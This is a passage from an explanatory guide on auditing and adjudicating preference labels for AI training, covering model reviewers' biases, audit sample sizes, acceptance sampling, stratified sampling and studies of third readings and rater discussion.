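Even recent models can be poor reviewers when a comparison has no answer to look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

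Researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion agreed with the result an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which is only narrowly above chance with so few pairs. The other models all scored within the range that guessing could produce, with the lowest at about 41%.

Baig and colleagues found two model biases that would matter in preference labeling. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A model reviewer could likewise apply the wrong criterion to thousands of labels, even with the right guideline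 in its prompt.

A different weakness appeared when Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four models grade 2,400 answers about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The answers were supposed to rely on supplied passages and decline when the passages were insufficient. The study measured agreement among the models with a version of kappa for more than two judges.

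| What the models judged | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the response answered or declined | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |

Franzone and colleagues attribute the low kappa for faithfulness to one dominant grade, since the judges called 86% of the answers fully supported. But chance agreement was the same for correctness, so the dominant grade can't explain the gap between faithfulness and correctness. A likelier reason is that the judges had a reference answer for correctness, while for faithfulness they had to check claims against the passages and choose among four grades.

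The researchers turned the grades into 1,220 preference labels and found that 91.7% kept their direction when they used the other judges' grades, while only 1.2% reversed. This high agreement came mostly from 957 labels that depended only on whether a response had answered or declined, 99.8% of which held. The totals imply that only about 62% of the other 263 did, with most of the rest presumably becoming ties. A team that reports one overall agreement rate for its model reviewers could easily miss this difference.

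### When agreement is weak evidence

High agreement between models would not show that model review helps either. Suppose a rater and a model reviewer are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. When they agree, the label is right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If the rater instead secretly copied the same model's answer, they would always agree, but the label would still be right only 80% of the time, so the review would add nothing.

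Raters do this in practice, as the dismissals on OpenAI's projects showed. Using a different model helps less if it learned from similar data. Four judges whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, by the earlier formula for counting independent voters.

Letting annotators use AI tools creates a milder form of the problem. Skywork's annotators could consult GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were also among the model judges. Some of the 93% match between guided models and gold labels may therefore reflect shared mistakes. The overlap could also make people without AI tools look worse than they were.

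### How supporters answer

Supporters can point out that human judgments are unreliable too. Before discussion and filtering for confidence, the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers and Fable 5 both had too little to work with, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 had no web search. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, although most of the other models showed no such gain.

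Several of the weaknesses also have simple fixes. Marta's team can run each comparison in both orders and send it to a person if the model's choice changes. It can also track the model's agreement with careful human judgments separately for facts, completeness and style, and let the model review only the kinds of comparison on which the two have matched. People would still review comparisons like the necklace one.

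The main safeguard against mistakes that raters and models share is a random human audit. Marta would draw a random sample from the whole batch, including labels the model approved, and judge each item without seeing the rater's label or the model's verdict (a later section covers how many she needs). If she checked only flagged labels, she could measure how often the model raises false alarms but not how often it misses errors. She also has to do the audit without a chatbot, so she should check the drug dose in the official leaflet.

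## How many labels an audit must check

Marta audited 100 labels and found six errors, but another random sample of 100 might have contained three or ten. How many labels she needs to check depends on what she will do with the result. To report the batch's error rate, or to tell whether the rate has changed since last month, she needs an estimate with a known margin of error. If she only has to decide whether to accept the batch or send it back, she can often stop sooner.

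### Estimating the error rate

A confidence interval is a range of error rates that are compatible with an audit's result. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend the exact interval, which dates from 1934. If an audit finds k errors, the lower limit L and upper limit U of a 95% interval satisfy

P(k or more errors, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

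P(k or fewer errors, if the true rate is U) = 0.025.

A rate below L would rarely produce as many errors as Marta found, and a rate above U would rarely produce so few. Across many audits, at least 95% of intervals built this way contain the true rate. The probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing labels from a batch without putting them back. Marta's interval runs from 47 to 248 wrong labels in her batch of 2,000, or about 2.4% to 12.4%.

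Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the bell curve, but it is unreliable when errors are rare. If Marta had found no errors, it would put the error rate at exactly 0% with no margin, whereas the exact interval would extend to 3.5%.

More checking narrows the interval slowly. The table assumes a large batch and an audit that finds errors in 6% of the labels.

| Labels checked | Errors found | 95% interval |
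|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1% to 17% |
| 100 | 6 | 2% to 13% |
| 200 | 12 | 3% to 10% |
| 500 | 30 | 4% to 8% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 5% to 8% |

Most published audits are near the top of this table. In Klie and colleagues' survey of text datasets, 64 of the 80 published error rates came from checking only part of the data, and the median sample was 200 items. No publication gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many used a round number such as 100. The survey recommends checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. At a true error rate of 5%, 456 items would give a margin of about two percentage points either way.

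*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that 30 to 50 items can be enough to detect a change of more than 0.05 in kappa when a model assigns simple labels. That seems optimistic, because with two equally common labels, a change of 0.05 in kappa on 50 items is little more than one label. The advice is easier to defend for its main purpose, which is to run a model repeatedly on the same items and notice when its labels shift.

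*IncompeBench* (2026), a test of music search, used a standard formula to choose its sample:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e².

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, e is the desired margin and p is the expected rate. With a margin of five points and p set to 0.5, the most cautious choice, n is 385. If the true error rate is near 5%, the same 385 items give a margin of about two points. *LongBanana* (2026), an image-generation benchmark, audited a much larger random sample, 5,604 of its 46,700 labels. Reviewers corrected 3.34% of them, which puts the rate for the full set between about 2.9% and 3.8%.

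### Why the TACRED estimate was so far off

A narrow interval is still misleading if the auditors apply the wrong standard. TACRED is a dataset of about 106,000 sentences, each with two marked names or terms and a label for the relation between them, such as employer, birthplace or none. Its makers checked 300 random labels and judged 6.7% of them wrong. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) later had the whole dataset relabeled for *Re-TACRED*, and 23.9% of the new labels differed from the old ones.

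The exact confidence interval for 20 errors in 300 labels runs from about 4% to 10%, so an unlucky draw is not a plausible explanation, although Klie and colleagues treat this case as a warning about small samples in their survey. If the same people had audited 3,000 labels by the same standard, they would probably have found a similar error rate with a narrower interval.

Stoica and colleagues changed the standard by rewriting some of the original definitions, which they found ambiguous. For example, "a native of Potomac" could no longer count as a statement about where someone lives. They widened one label to cover sentences in which a name and a pronoun refer to the same person. Such sentences made up nearly 10% of TACRED, so this change could account for roughly ten points of the gap. They also removed nearly 15,000 sentences because the text wasn't in English or the marked words were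 ambiguous.

Some of the original labels were certainly wrong, but the 23.9% figure does not count only mistakes under the original rules. Marta would have the same problem if she judged last month's labels by this month's guidelines.

### Deciding whether to accept a batch

Acceptance sampling is a method for accepting or rejecting a batch without estimating its error rate precisely. The US military first used it to check equipment on delivery. A buyer chooses an acceptable error rate, p_a, and a higher, unacceptable one, p_r. The buyer then checks n labels and accepts the batch if the number of errors, X, is no greater than a limit c. The plan must meet two conditions:

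P(X ≤ c, if the true rate is p_a) ≥ 1 − α

P(X ≤ c, if the true rate is p_r) ≤ β.

The producer's risk, α, is the chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate is acceptable. It falls on the vendor, which may have to redo good work. The consumer's risk, β, is the chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is unacceptable, and it falls on the developer. Error rates between the acceptable rate, p_a, and the unacceptable rate, p_r, form the indifference zone, where either decision is tolerable.

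The share of accepted batches that are bad differs from the consumer's risk because it also depends on what the vendor delivers. Suppose α is 5%, β is 20%, and every batch is either at p_a or at p_r. About 17% of accepted batches will be bad if half of those delivered are bad, and about 2% if one in ten is.

#### Single, double and sequential plans

In a single plan, the reviewer checks one sample of fixed size. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues consider batches of 1,000 under two sets of requirements. The relaxed set has p_a at 2%, p_r at 5%, α at 5% and β at 20%. The smallest plan that meets it checks 175 labels and allows six errors. The strict set has p_a at 1%, p_r at 3%, α at 1% and β at 10%. Its smallest plan checks 360 labels and allows seven errors.

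The paper's figure lists larger plans of 428 and 425 labels, each allowing eight errors. The 428-label plan fits a consumer's risk of 5% instead of 10%. The 425 is probably a misprint for 245, which is the right size for a consumer's risk of 10% instead of 20%.

A double plan lets the reviewer decide on some batches after the first sample. In the paper's relaxed version, the reviewer checks 144 labels, accepts the batch if there are three errors or fewer, and rejects it if there are more than nine. With four to nine errors, the reviewer checks another 144 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain no more than nine errors in total. When the true error rate is 2%, the first sample is enough for about 68% of batches, so the reviewer checks about 190 labels on average. A single plan with the same risks always requires 245. The reviewer can check even fewer labels under the double plan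 by stopping the second sample at the tenth error in total.

In a sequential plan, the reviewer decides after every label whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue checking. Very good and very bad batches need few checks, but a batch in the indifference zone can need many. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the number of checked labels reaches the sample size of the corresponding single plan, and then applying that plan's limit.

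They simulated these plans on two datasets with known errors. CoNLL-2003, in which annotators marked names in news text, had errors in 6.4% of its sentences. IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, had errors in 2.0%. The table gives the average number of items checked. The confidence intervals assume the acceptable error rate.

| Method | CoNLL-2003, relaxed | CoNLL-2003, strict | IMDB, relaxed | IMDB, strict |
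|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 288 | 803 | 260 | 992 |
| Single plan | 278 | 585 | 305 | 682 |
| Double plan, stopping early | 185 | 361 | 348 | 683 |
| Sequential plan with a cap | 98 | 92 | 155 | 462 |

The researchers report needing up to 50% fewer checks than with confidence intervals. Sequential plans did even better on CoNLL-2003 because its error rate was far above both limits. But on IMDB under the relaxed requirements, the single plan needed more checks than the confidence interval did. Under the strict requirements, the IMDB results were inconclusive, as expected for an error rate inside the indifference zone. The researchers had not yet tried the plans in a live labeling project.

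### What the 10% and 90% rule lets through

For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues required researchers to check at least 10% of each batch and agree with at least 90% of the labels they checked. The risks of this rule change with the size of the batch. In a batch of 500 labels, researchers who check the minimum of 50 can disagree with up to five and still accept the batch. The table gives the exact chance of acceptance when researchers check the minimum.

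| Batch size | Labels checked | Disagreements allowed | 5% true disagreement | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 92.3% | 73.8% | 53.8% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 97.0% | 61.7% | 20.5% | 4.0% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | about 100% | 54% | under 0.1% | about 0% |

If researchers would dispute one label in five, a batch of 100 labels still has a better than one-in-three chance of passing the audit, while a batch of 5,000 has almost none.

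The number of labels checked matters far more than the percentage of the batch checked. For a sample of 50, the binomial distribution, which assumes an infinite batch, gives acceptance chances of 96%, 62%, 22% and 5%, close to the exact figures for a batch of 500. Checking 50 labels out of 5,000 (1%) would therefore be almost as informative as checking 50 out of 500 (10%).

This gives a vendor with weak raters a reason to deliver small batches, which a developer can remove by requiring a minimum number of checks. A vendor can also return a rejected batch unchanged. If researchers draw a new sample each time, a batch of 500 with 15% disagreement has about an even chance of passing within three attempts. The developer can close this loophole by keeping the earlier results.

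Other projects use different percentages. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a video benchmark, had reviewers inspect 20% of each batch. If more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, a different annotator relabeled the whole batch. For a batch of 500, checking 100 labels instead of 50 cuts the chance of accepting a batch with a 15% error rate from 20.5% to about 8%. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes three successive checks. GPT-4 inspected 20% of the labels, a human quality team sampled 10% and required at least 85% quality, and researchers then inspected 5% to 10% of the final batch.

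### When the reviewer is wrong too

All these calculations treat the reviewer's judgment as correct. Suppose a comparison has one right answer out of two, the rater is right with probability a and the reviewer with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r).

If an auditor, Marta, and a rater each choose between two labels with 90% accuracy and make errors independently, they agree 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. If Marta counts every disagreement as the rater's error, she would report an 18% error rate for a rater whose true rate is 10%. In a check of 50 labels that allows five disagreements, the rater would pass only about 9% of the time.

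A 90% agreement threshold can thus demand much more than 90% accuracy.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Rater accuracy needed for 90% agreement on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 98% | 92% |
| 95% | 94% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 85% | Impossible |

OpenAI's researchers on the Reddit summary project agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If they were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, each was right about 84% of the time. Even a perfect rater would then have matched any one of them only 84% of the time, and would usually have failed a rule requiring 90% agreement. Some of the disagreements were probably matters of taste rather than mistakes, but the threshold would be just as hard to meet.

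*BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset of safety judgments and preferences, used the same 10% and 90% terms. Agreement between researchers and raters rose over two months from 60–70% to 88–92%. Under the same assumptions, the later figures imply that each side was right about 94% to 96% of the time. However, raters who learn a reviewer's habits may also learn the reviewer's mistakes, which raises agreement without raising accuracy.

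#### Reviewers who see the label first

Suppose a reviewer who can see the rater's choice accepts half the labels without checking them and judges the other half independently. If the rater and reviewer are each 90% accurate, they will agree 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 91% of the time. The chance of passing the 50-label check rises from 9% to about 71%, even though the labels are no better.

Bad work can also pass if the reviewer approves labels without thinking. When that happens for seven labels in ten, a rater who is right only 70% of the time will still reach about 90% agreement. A team that has always met a 90% threshold may therefore have accurate raters or inattentive reviewers.

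For *RSI-Prime* (2026), a project on training models to train other models, reviewers audited 400 decision records with the labels and rationales in view. They accepted between 97.5% and 99.5% on each of three measures. Two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.866 on decision quality before adjudication, so they mostly accepted and rejected the same records, but this agreement doesn't show what they would have chosen without seeing the labels and rationales. On *IncompeBench*, by contrast, reviewers listened to the music and gave their own ratings without seeing the model's label.

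Marta already judges without seeing the rater's label. She can combine the two approaches by sending the comparisons on which she and the rater disagree to another reviewer, who sees both choices but not who made them. Only mistakes this reviewer confirms count against the rater. This removes many of Marta's own errors from the count, but it misses the roughly 1% of comparisons that she and a rater both get wrong.

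### Choosing which labels to check

#### Audits of individual raters

A sample large enough to audit a batch may be far too small to assess one rater. Marta's 100 checks come to about 12 for each of her eight raters. If a rater has one error in 12 checks, the 95% interval for that rater's error rate is 0.2% to 38%.

Comparing raters on so little evidence can easily lead to unfair decisions. If all eight have a true error rate of 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have two or more errors in the labels checked that week, and so appear to have an error rate of 17% or higher. Marta would do better to pool about eight weeks of results, or to check more of a rater's work before acting on a bad week.

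*Aegis2.0* (2025), an AI safety dataset, had a heavier audit schedule, in which project leads re-evaluated at least 15 random items out of every 100. Fifteen checks are still too few to judge a rater, but the project's datasets usually contained 2,000 to 4,000 prompts, so a rater who worked through one would have at least 300 to 600 checks. Wen and colleagues' raters each averaged about 40 three-way comparisons a day, so a 30% check covers about 12 a day per rater.

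A fixed limit on bad results is harder on people who do more work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a limit of two low-quality explanations per rater for its Community Alignment dataset. If auditors would give 5% of a good rater's explanations a low grade, that rater has a 12% chance of reaching two low grades after 12 audited explanations and a 96% chance after 100. A limit on the rate of low grades, with a minimum number of checks, would avoid this.

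#### Stratified samples

A simple random sample may contain very few items of a rare but important kind. Stratified sampling divides the batch into groups and draws from each. Suppose Marta's batch has 1,600 shopping questions and 400 medical ones, and she checks 50 of each. She finds two errors in the shopping sample and ten in the medical one, or 4% and 20%. The overall estimate must reflect the groups' sizes:

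0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%.

The unweighted error rate is 12%, or 12 errors in 100 labels. This rate gives medical questions too much weight, since they make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the batch.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) allows a rare comparison between a stratified estimate and a full count. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories of nearly equal size. An earlier audit of 1,000 training pages from each category estimated that 9.8% of labels were wrong or had an equally valid alternative. Seven student volunteers then reviewed every page over about two years, and the figure for the training pages was 10.45%. The earlier audit had sampled 5% of the training pages, and its estimate was within one percentage point of the full count.

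The gap was small but still larger than chance would readily explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people notice some errors only after seeing many similar pages. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", and reviewers realized that they were more common under "presentation" only after reading a large part of both categories. The full count also showed differences that an average doesn't show, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

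A team should choose its groups and draw its sample before anyone sees the results. *EgoIntent* (2026), another video benchmark, did this for an audit of 756 of its 3,014 items, a sample that covered every scene and source video. Fixing the sample in advance stops a team from drawing another when it dislikes the results of the first.

#### Errors that come in clusters

Errors often occur together, because one tired rater or one misread rule can spoil a whole afternoon's work. If Marta draws individual labels at random from the entire batch, her exact interval for that batch remains valid. The trouble starts when she saves time by opening ten work sessions and checking ten labels in each. If errors within a session have a correlation of 0.1, the earlier formula for counting independent voters applies to her sample too:

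100 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 53.

Her 100 checks give about as much information as 53 checks spread across the batch. The same problem arises when several related comparisons come from one prompt. She should then treat the prompt as the unit and allow for this in her margin of error. Assigning prompts by subject, as Wen and colleagues did, can also concentrate one specialist's misreading in a single category.

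However, clusters help reviewers find more errors. In the *LongBanana* audit, reviewers checked related labels whenever they found an error. These extra checks improve the data, but the estimated error rate must exclude the extra labels because reviewers chose them for being suspicious.

#### Why flagged labels can't give the overall rate

The same applies to labels that a model has flagged. In the earlier example of model review, the 100 labels flagged in Marta's batch contained 40 errors and the other 1,900 contained about 80. If she checks only the flagged labels, she finds an error rate of 40% in a batch whose true rate is 6%.

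She can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the unflagged labels. Suppose she checks 100 of them and finds four errors. Each sampled label represents 19 unflagged labels, so the estimated total is 40 + 4 × 19 = 116 errors, or 5.8% of the batch. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged part, and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 11%. More generally, each audited label should have a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. The method fails if some labels have no chance of selection.

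Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, show how different the two kinds of sample can be. They ran 49 models on TACRED's development and test data, and trained linguists then checked every example where at least half the models disagreed with the label. The linguists revised 52% of these labels in the development data and 50% in the test data. In control groups of examples where at least 39 models agreed with the label, they revised 8% in the development data and 9% in the test data.

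Klie and colleagues' survey cites this work for an error rate of around 50% in the dataset, but that figure covers only the flagged examples, about 12% of the test set. If the control group's error rate held for the rest, the overall rate would be about 14%. That estimate is rough because nobody checked the examples of middling difficulty, and the control group contained very few examples labeled "no relation", although these made up nearly four fifths of the dataset.

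Flagging also misses errors that a model has learned to repeat. RVL-CDIP includes placeholder pages with the text "image not available", most of them labeled as advertisements. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholder pages in the test set. Flagging disagreements between predictions and labels would have caught the 11 pages with some other label and passed the 43 labeled as advertisements.

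### Using random audits to decide which labels skip review

A random audit can also control how much work a model does without human review. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, developed a method called CARED for pathologists who label cell types on tissue slides. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of one and sizes the sets so that they contain the right label a chosen share of the time.

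1. A model scores every possible label for each cell in a batch, and the software keeps the labels that score above a threshold.
2. The software draws a random share of the batch, typically 10%, for an expert to label.
3. Among the other cells, it accepts the model's label if no more than one label passed the threshold. If several did, an expert later chooses from them.
4. It compares the expert's labels with the sets for the audited cells and adjusts the threshold before the next batch.

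For each cell type, the adjustment is

new level = old level + γ × (target × number audited − number missed),

where γ sets the size of the step and a miss is an audited cell whose set lacked the right label. With a target of 10%, 50 audited cells and eight misses, the level falls by 3γ. The software then keeps more labels in each set, which sends more cells to experts.

In the long run, the share of misses settles at the target for every cell type that keeps appearing. This holds even if the tissue or the model changes, because a random audit represents each batch as it is. In tests with a 10% target and a 10% audit, up to 70% of cells went without expert review. The method rightly accepted almost no labels automatically for a rare type of pancreatic cell that was difficult for the model to label.

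The guarantee holds only over the long run, so a single weekly batch can do much worse. It also counts errors as a share of all cells, not just those the model labeled alone. If 70% of cells skip review, up to 14% of those automatic labels could be wrong without the overall error rate exceeding 10%. The main tests used existing reference labels in place of experts, and a smaller test used 1,374 labels that an annotator made while working through a slide.

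Zhang, Huang and Jin did not test CARED on preference labels, but the same steps could work for a two-way choice. The software would accept A or B when only one passed the threshold and send the comparison to Marta when both did. A 10% audit would require her to do 200 checks a week, twice as many as she does now. She would also need a target error rate well below 10%, since only 6% of her raters' labels are wrong now, and a lower target would leave more comparisons for people to judge. The method would still treat her labels as correct, so the software would learn to reproduce her mistakes.

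## Whether adjudication finds the better answer

When two labelers disagree, adjudication improves the data only if the adjudicator picks the better response more often than the team would have without one.

Suppose two raters judge every comparison, each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 62.5% of comparisons, and 90% of those labels are right. On the other 37.5%, exactly one of them is right, so keeping either rater's label would be right only half the time. If an adjudicator settles these disagreements with 90% accuracy, the whole batch reaches 90% (0.5625 + 0.375 × 0.9). This is as accurate as having the adjudicator judge every comparison, but the adjudicator reads only 37.5% of them.

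But the comparisons that two raters disagree on are probably harder than average, so Marta may do worse on them than on the rest. If she is right on only 60% of them, the batch is 79% accurate, barely better than one rater working alone. These figures also hold only if each comparison has a right answer, and disputes over taste have none.

### Six ways to settle a split

| Method | What decides the label | Who can dominate |
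|---|---|---|
| Third vote | Another rater's independent reading | The third rater, who decides alone |
| Senior decision | A reviewer's reading, sometimes with the raters' reasons | The reviewer, whose tastes affect every ruling |
| Discussion | Both raters' reasons and anything they notice on rereading | The more confident or stubborn rater |
| Panel | Several experts' readings, then their arguments | The most senior member or the first to speak |
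| Escalation | The case as lower layers describe it, plus knowledge of what the developer wants | The last person to rule, and whoever writes the summary |
| Dropping the comparison | Only the fact that raters disagreed | Any rater, since one dissent removes it |

*A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance* (Ahmadi, 2019) describes several rules testing agencies have for using a third score. Under "expert judgment", the third score replaces the first two. Under "parity", the agency averages all three. Under "tertium quid", it averages the third score with the closer of the first two and discards the other. On a scale from −3 to 3, if Dan gives 2, Priya gives −2 and Marta then gives 1, the results are 1, 0.33 and 1.5 respectively.

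When two raters disagree on a plain choice between A and B, the rules all give the same label, because the third person's pick always gets two votes out of three. A rater who started last week has as much power over the label in that role as Marta would.

On finer scales, the rule for resolving disagreements matters. Johnson et al. (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four methods that testing agencies commonly used. Some gave more reliable scores than others, some may have inflated reliability, and the choice of method could change how many papers passed. Tertium quid probably inflates reliability, for the same reason that dropping outliers raised agreement in the HelpSteer datasets.

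The form and the voting rule also affect how many disputes reach a senior person. In *SAFETUTORS*, a benchmark for AI tutors (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), three crowd workers checked whether each student question tested the kind of bad tutoring it was meant to. The majority answer won, and a senior researcher settled the 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) on which all three workers differed. At that rate, Marta would make 84 rulings a week.

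The three workers could all give different answers only because the form had a third option, "unsure". Three votes on a forced choice between A and B always produce a majority, so no comparison would reach Marta, even if the vote was 2 to 1. The benchmark's totals are also inconsistent. Its 24 workers judged 150 items each, for a total of 3,600 judgments, which is enough for three votes on only 1,200 items. If the 152 disputed items came from 1,200, then 12.7% of items were disputed.

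### What third readings did for essay scores

In *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, Hill (2001) measured the effect of a third reading on essays by more than 1,500 Pennsylvania students. Two separate teams of three scorers marked every essay from 1 to 4 on five qualities, so Hill could work out what each team would have decided with and without its third scorer.

| | No third reading | Third reading after any disagreement |
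|---|---|---|
| Essays needing a third reading | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the two teams' totals | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average gap between totals | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Totals within two points | 56% | 68% |
| One team passes the essay, the other fails it | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The rise from 56% to 68% was itself mostly an effect of arithmetic. Adjudication nearly always produced even totals, and when Hill rounded the other totals up to even numbers, 64% were already within two points.

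Narrower rules required fewer third scorings and worked about as well. When a third scorer read only the 18% of essays that one scorer had passed and the other had failed, the teams conflicted on 13%. Judging students on more essays helped more. When Hill used three essays per student instead of one, the teams conflicted on 8% to 9% of students, with or without adjudication.

These results probably understate what a third vote can do for preference labels. An essay's total adds two people's scores, so some of their errors cancel out. Choices between A and B can't be averaged this way, and in the example with 75% accurate raters, a third vote raises accuracy from 75% to 84.4%. Hill also measured whether two teams agreed, which can't reveal a mistake that both made. Still, the result for three essays suggests that a reward model, which learns from thousands of comparisons, may gain more from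 a new comparison than from adjudicating an old one. A later section compares the costs.

### Whether discussion improves the label

Instead of bringing in a third person, many teams ask the two raters to discuss their disagreement. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) summarizes a 2005 experiment in which Johnson, Penny and three colleagues tested whether discussion makes essay scores more accurate. They compared both the scores raters reached by discussion and the averages of the raters' original scores with an expert committee's scores. The two methods came about equally close to the committee's overall scores. Discussion did slightly better on content and organization, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

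Ahmadi describes the same experiment more favorably, reporting that discussion scores correlated better with the experts' scores. But Ahmadi also cites a 1999 study that found little gain in precision, and quotes Smolik's 2008 conclusion that discussion "does not function satisfactorily as a score resolution method". The evidence suggests that discussing an essay works about as well as averaging two scores, and averaging takes no extra time. For preference labels, the nearest equivalent to averaging is to record how the reviewers split.

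*Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* (Trace, Janssen and Meier, 2017) analyzed 524 scores from an English placement exam. Negotiation didn't change how harsh or lenient raters were overall, but it greatly reduced measured bias, meaning unusual harshness or leniency toward particular students or parts of the scoring guide. Some of that reduction may be automatic, because raters who move toward each other's scores will differ less about a particular student even if the new score is worse.

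#### Who gives way

Lindhardsen recorded ten pairs of experienced raters discussing 150 essays from a Danish high school English exam. The pairs had already agreed on the scores for 70. Of the 80 disputed scores, they settled 15 at the midpoint, and on the other 65 one rater moved further than the other. In most of these disputes the scores were one point apart and half points weren't allowed, so one rater had to accept the other's score, as one must when two raters disagree over whether response A or B is better.

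In six of the ten pairs, the rater who talked less prevailed more often. Hans did about two thirds of the talking in his pair but prevailed twice, while his partner prevailed four times. The most one-sided result was Astrid's nine wins to Helle's one. In any one pair with ten such disputes, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Astrid may have won so often because she was domineering or because she was the better judge.

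In 95% of the disputed cases, the raters thought the final score was more accurate than their own. Lindhardsen warns that the raters, who were experienced members of a national rating corps, may have wanted to justify their jobs. Nobody compared the final scores with an outside standard.

A Google rater's account to Bansal of bullying in consensus meetings is less reassuring, though it comes from one worker and doesn't show how common the problem is. If two equally accurate raters split and the pushier one always wins, the final label is right half the time. The meeting then takes up two people's time and does no better than choosing between their labels at random, while a third independent rater would have been right 75% of the time.

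A team that keeps both raters' first labels can check whether discussion leads them to the better answer. It can count how often each rater gives way, then send a sample of the settled disputes to someone who sees neither rater's label. If that person agrees with the final label only about half the time, the discussions probably aren't improving the labels.

### Disputes that a second look can settle

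Discussion looks more useful when one person can point to something another missed. In the Google study *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, then reviewed every image on which they differed until all three agreed.

On a test set of 1,958 photographs, individual specialists initially identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the group ultimately judged moderate or worse. A majority vote of their first grades identified 88.1%, and the group identified the other 11.9% only through discussion.

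These figures use the group's final grades as the standard, so they can't prove that the discussion reached the right answer. The causes of disagreement are better evidence. Three other eye doctors graded the same photographs, and a specialist reviewed the 193 on which their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus. In 36% the doctors had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and 20% involved marks such as dust on the lens. Reviewers can check for these errors by looking at the photograph again, just as they can check a false claim about a drug dose.

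Other disputes came from the rules. Some specialists had been using the wrong distance from the center of the retina when judging a related condition, and the discussions corrected this. The specialists also agreed on narrower definitions to settle gray areas between grades. Those definitions made the grades more consistent, but they added to the standard, as Marta did with her rule about everyday purchases.

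#### A test of which disputes people resolve

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) studied groups of crowd workers who disagreed about either whether a product review was sarcastic or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Each of the 308 groups started with two people on one side and one on the other, but in about a third of them one member dropped out, leaving an even split.

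The procedure made it hard for workers to bully each other into an answer. They argued in a text chat under made-up names, then chose their final answers privately. They could also answer "irresolvable" instead of pretending to agree. However, they could earn a bonus if the whole group answered correctly, which may have encouraged some to go along with the others.

Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In the study's statistical model, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower when everyone blamed taste than when nobody did, and about 77% lower for each of the other two causes. But workers named these causes after the discussion, and some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree.

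Groups also agreed less often when their members wrote similar amounts. Perhaps one person with a clear argument can settle a dispute quickly, or a persistent one can wear the others down. The final answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that discussion can make answers more accurate, though only 25 of the 40 sentences about people and places had an official answer. The findings suggest that labeling teams ask both raters for a short reason before arranging a discussion. A discussion is worth arranging if one rater writes "the dose is wrong" and the other doesn't mention the dose, but it is unlikely to help if they differ only in whether they like lists.

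### What the adjudicator should see

Anchoring is the tendency to judge closer to an answer one has already seen. Exam boards guard against it by hiding scores, and Lindhardsen quotes a textbook advising that raters not see one another's scores. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of eye screening in Liberia, two optometrists graded images without seeing each other's grades, the AI system's results or the patients' histories. A senior eye doctor settled their disagreements.

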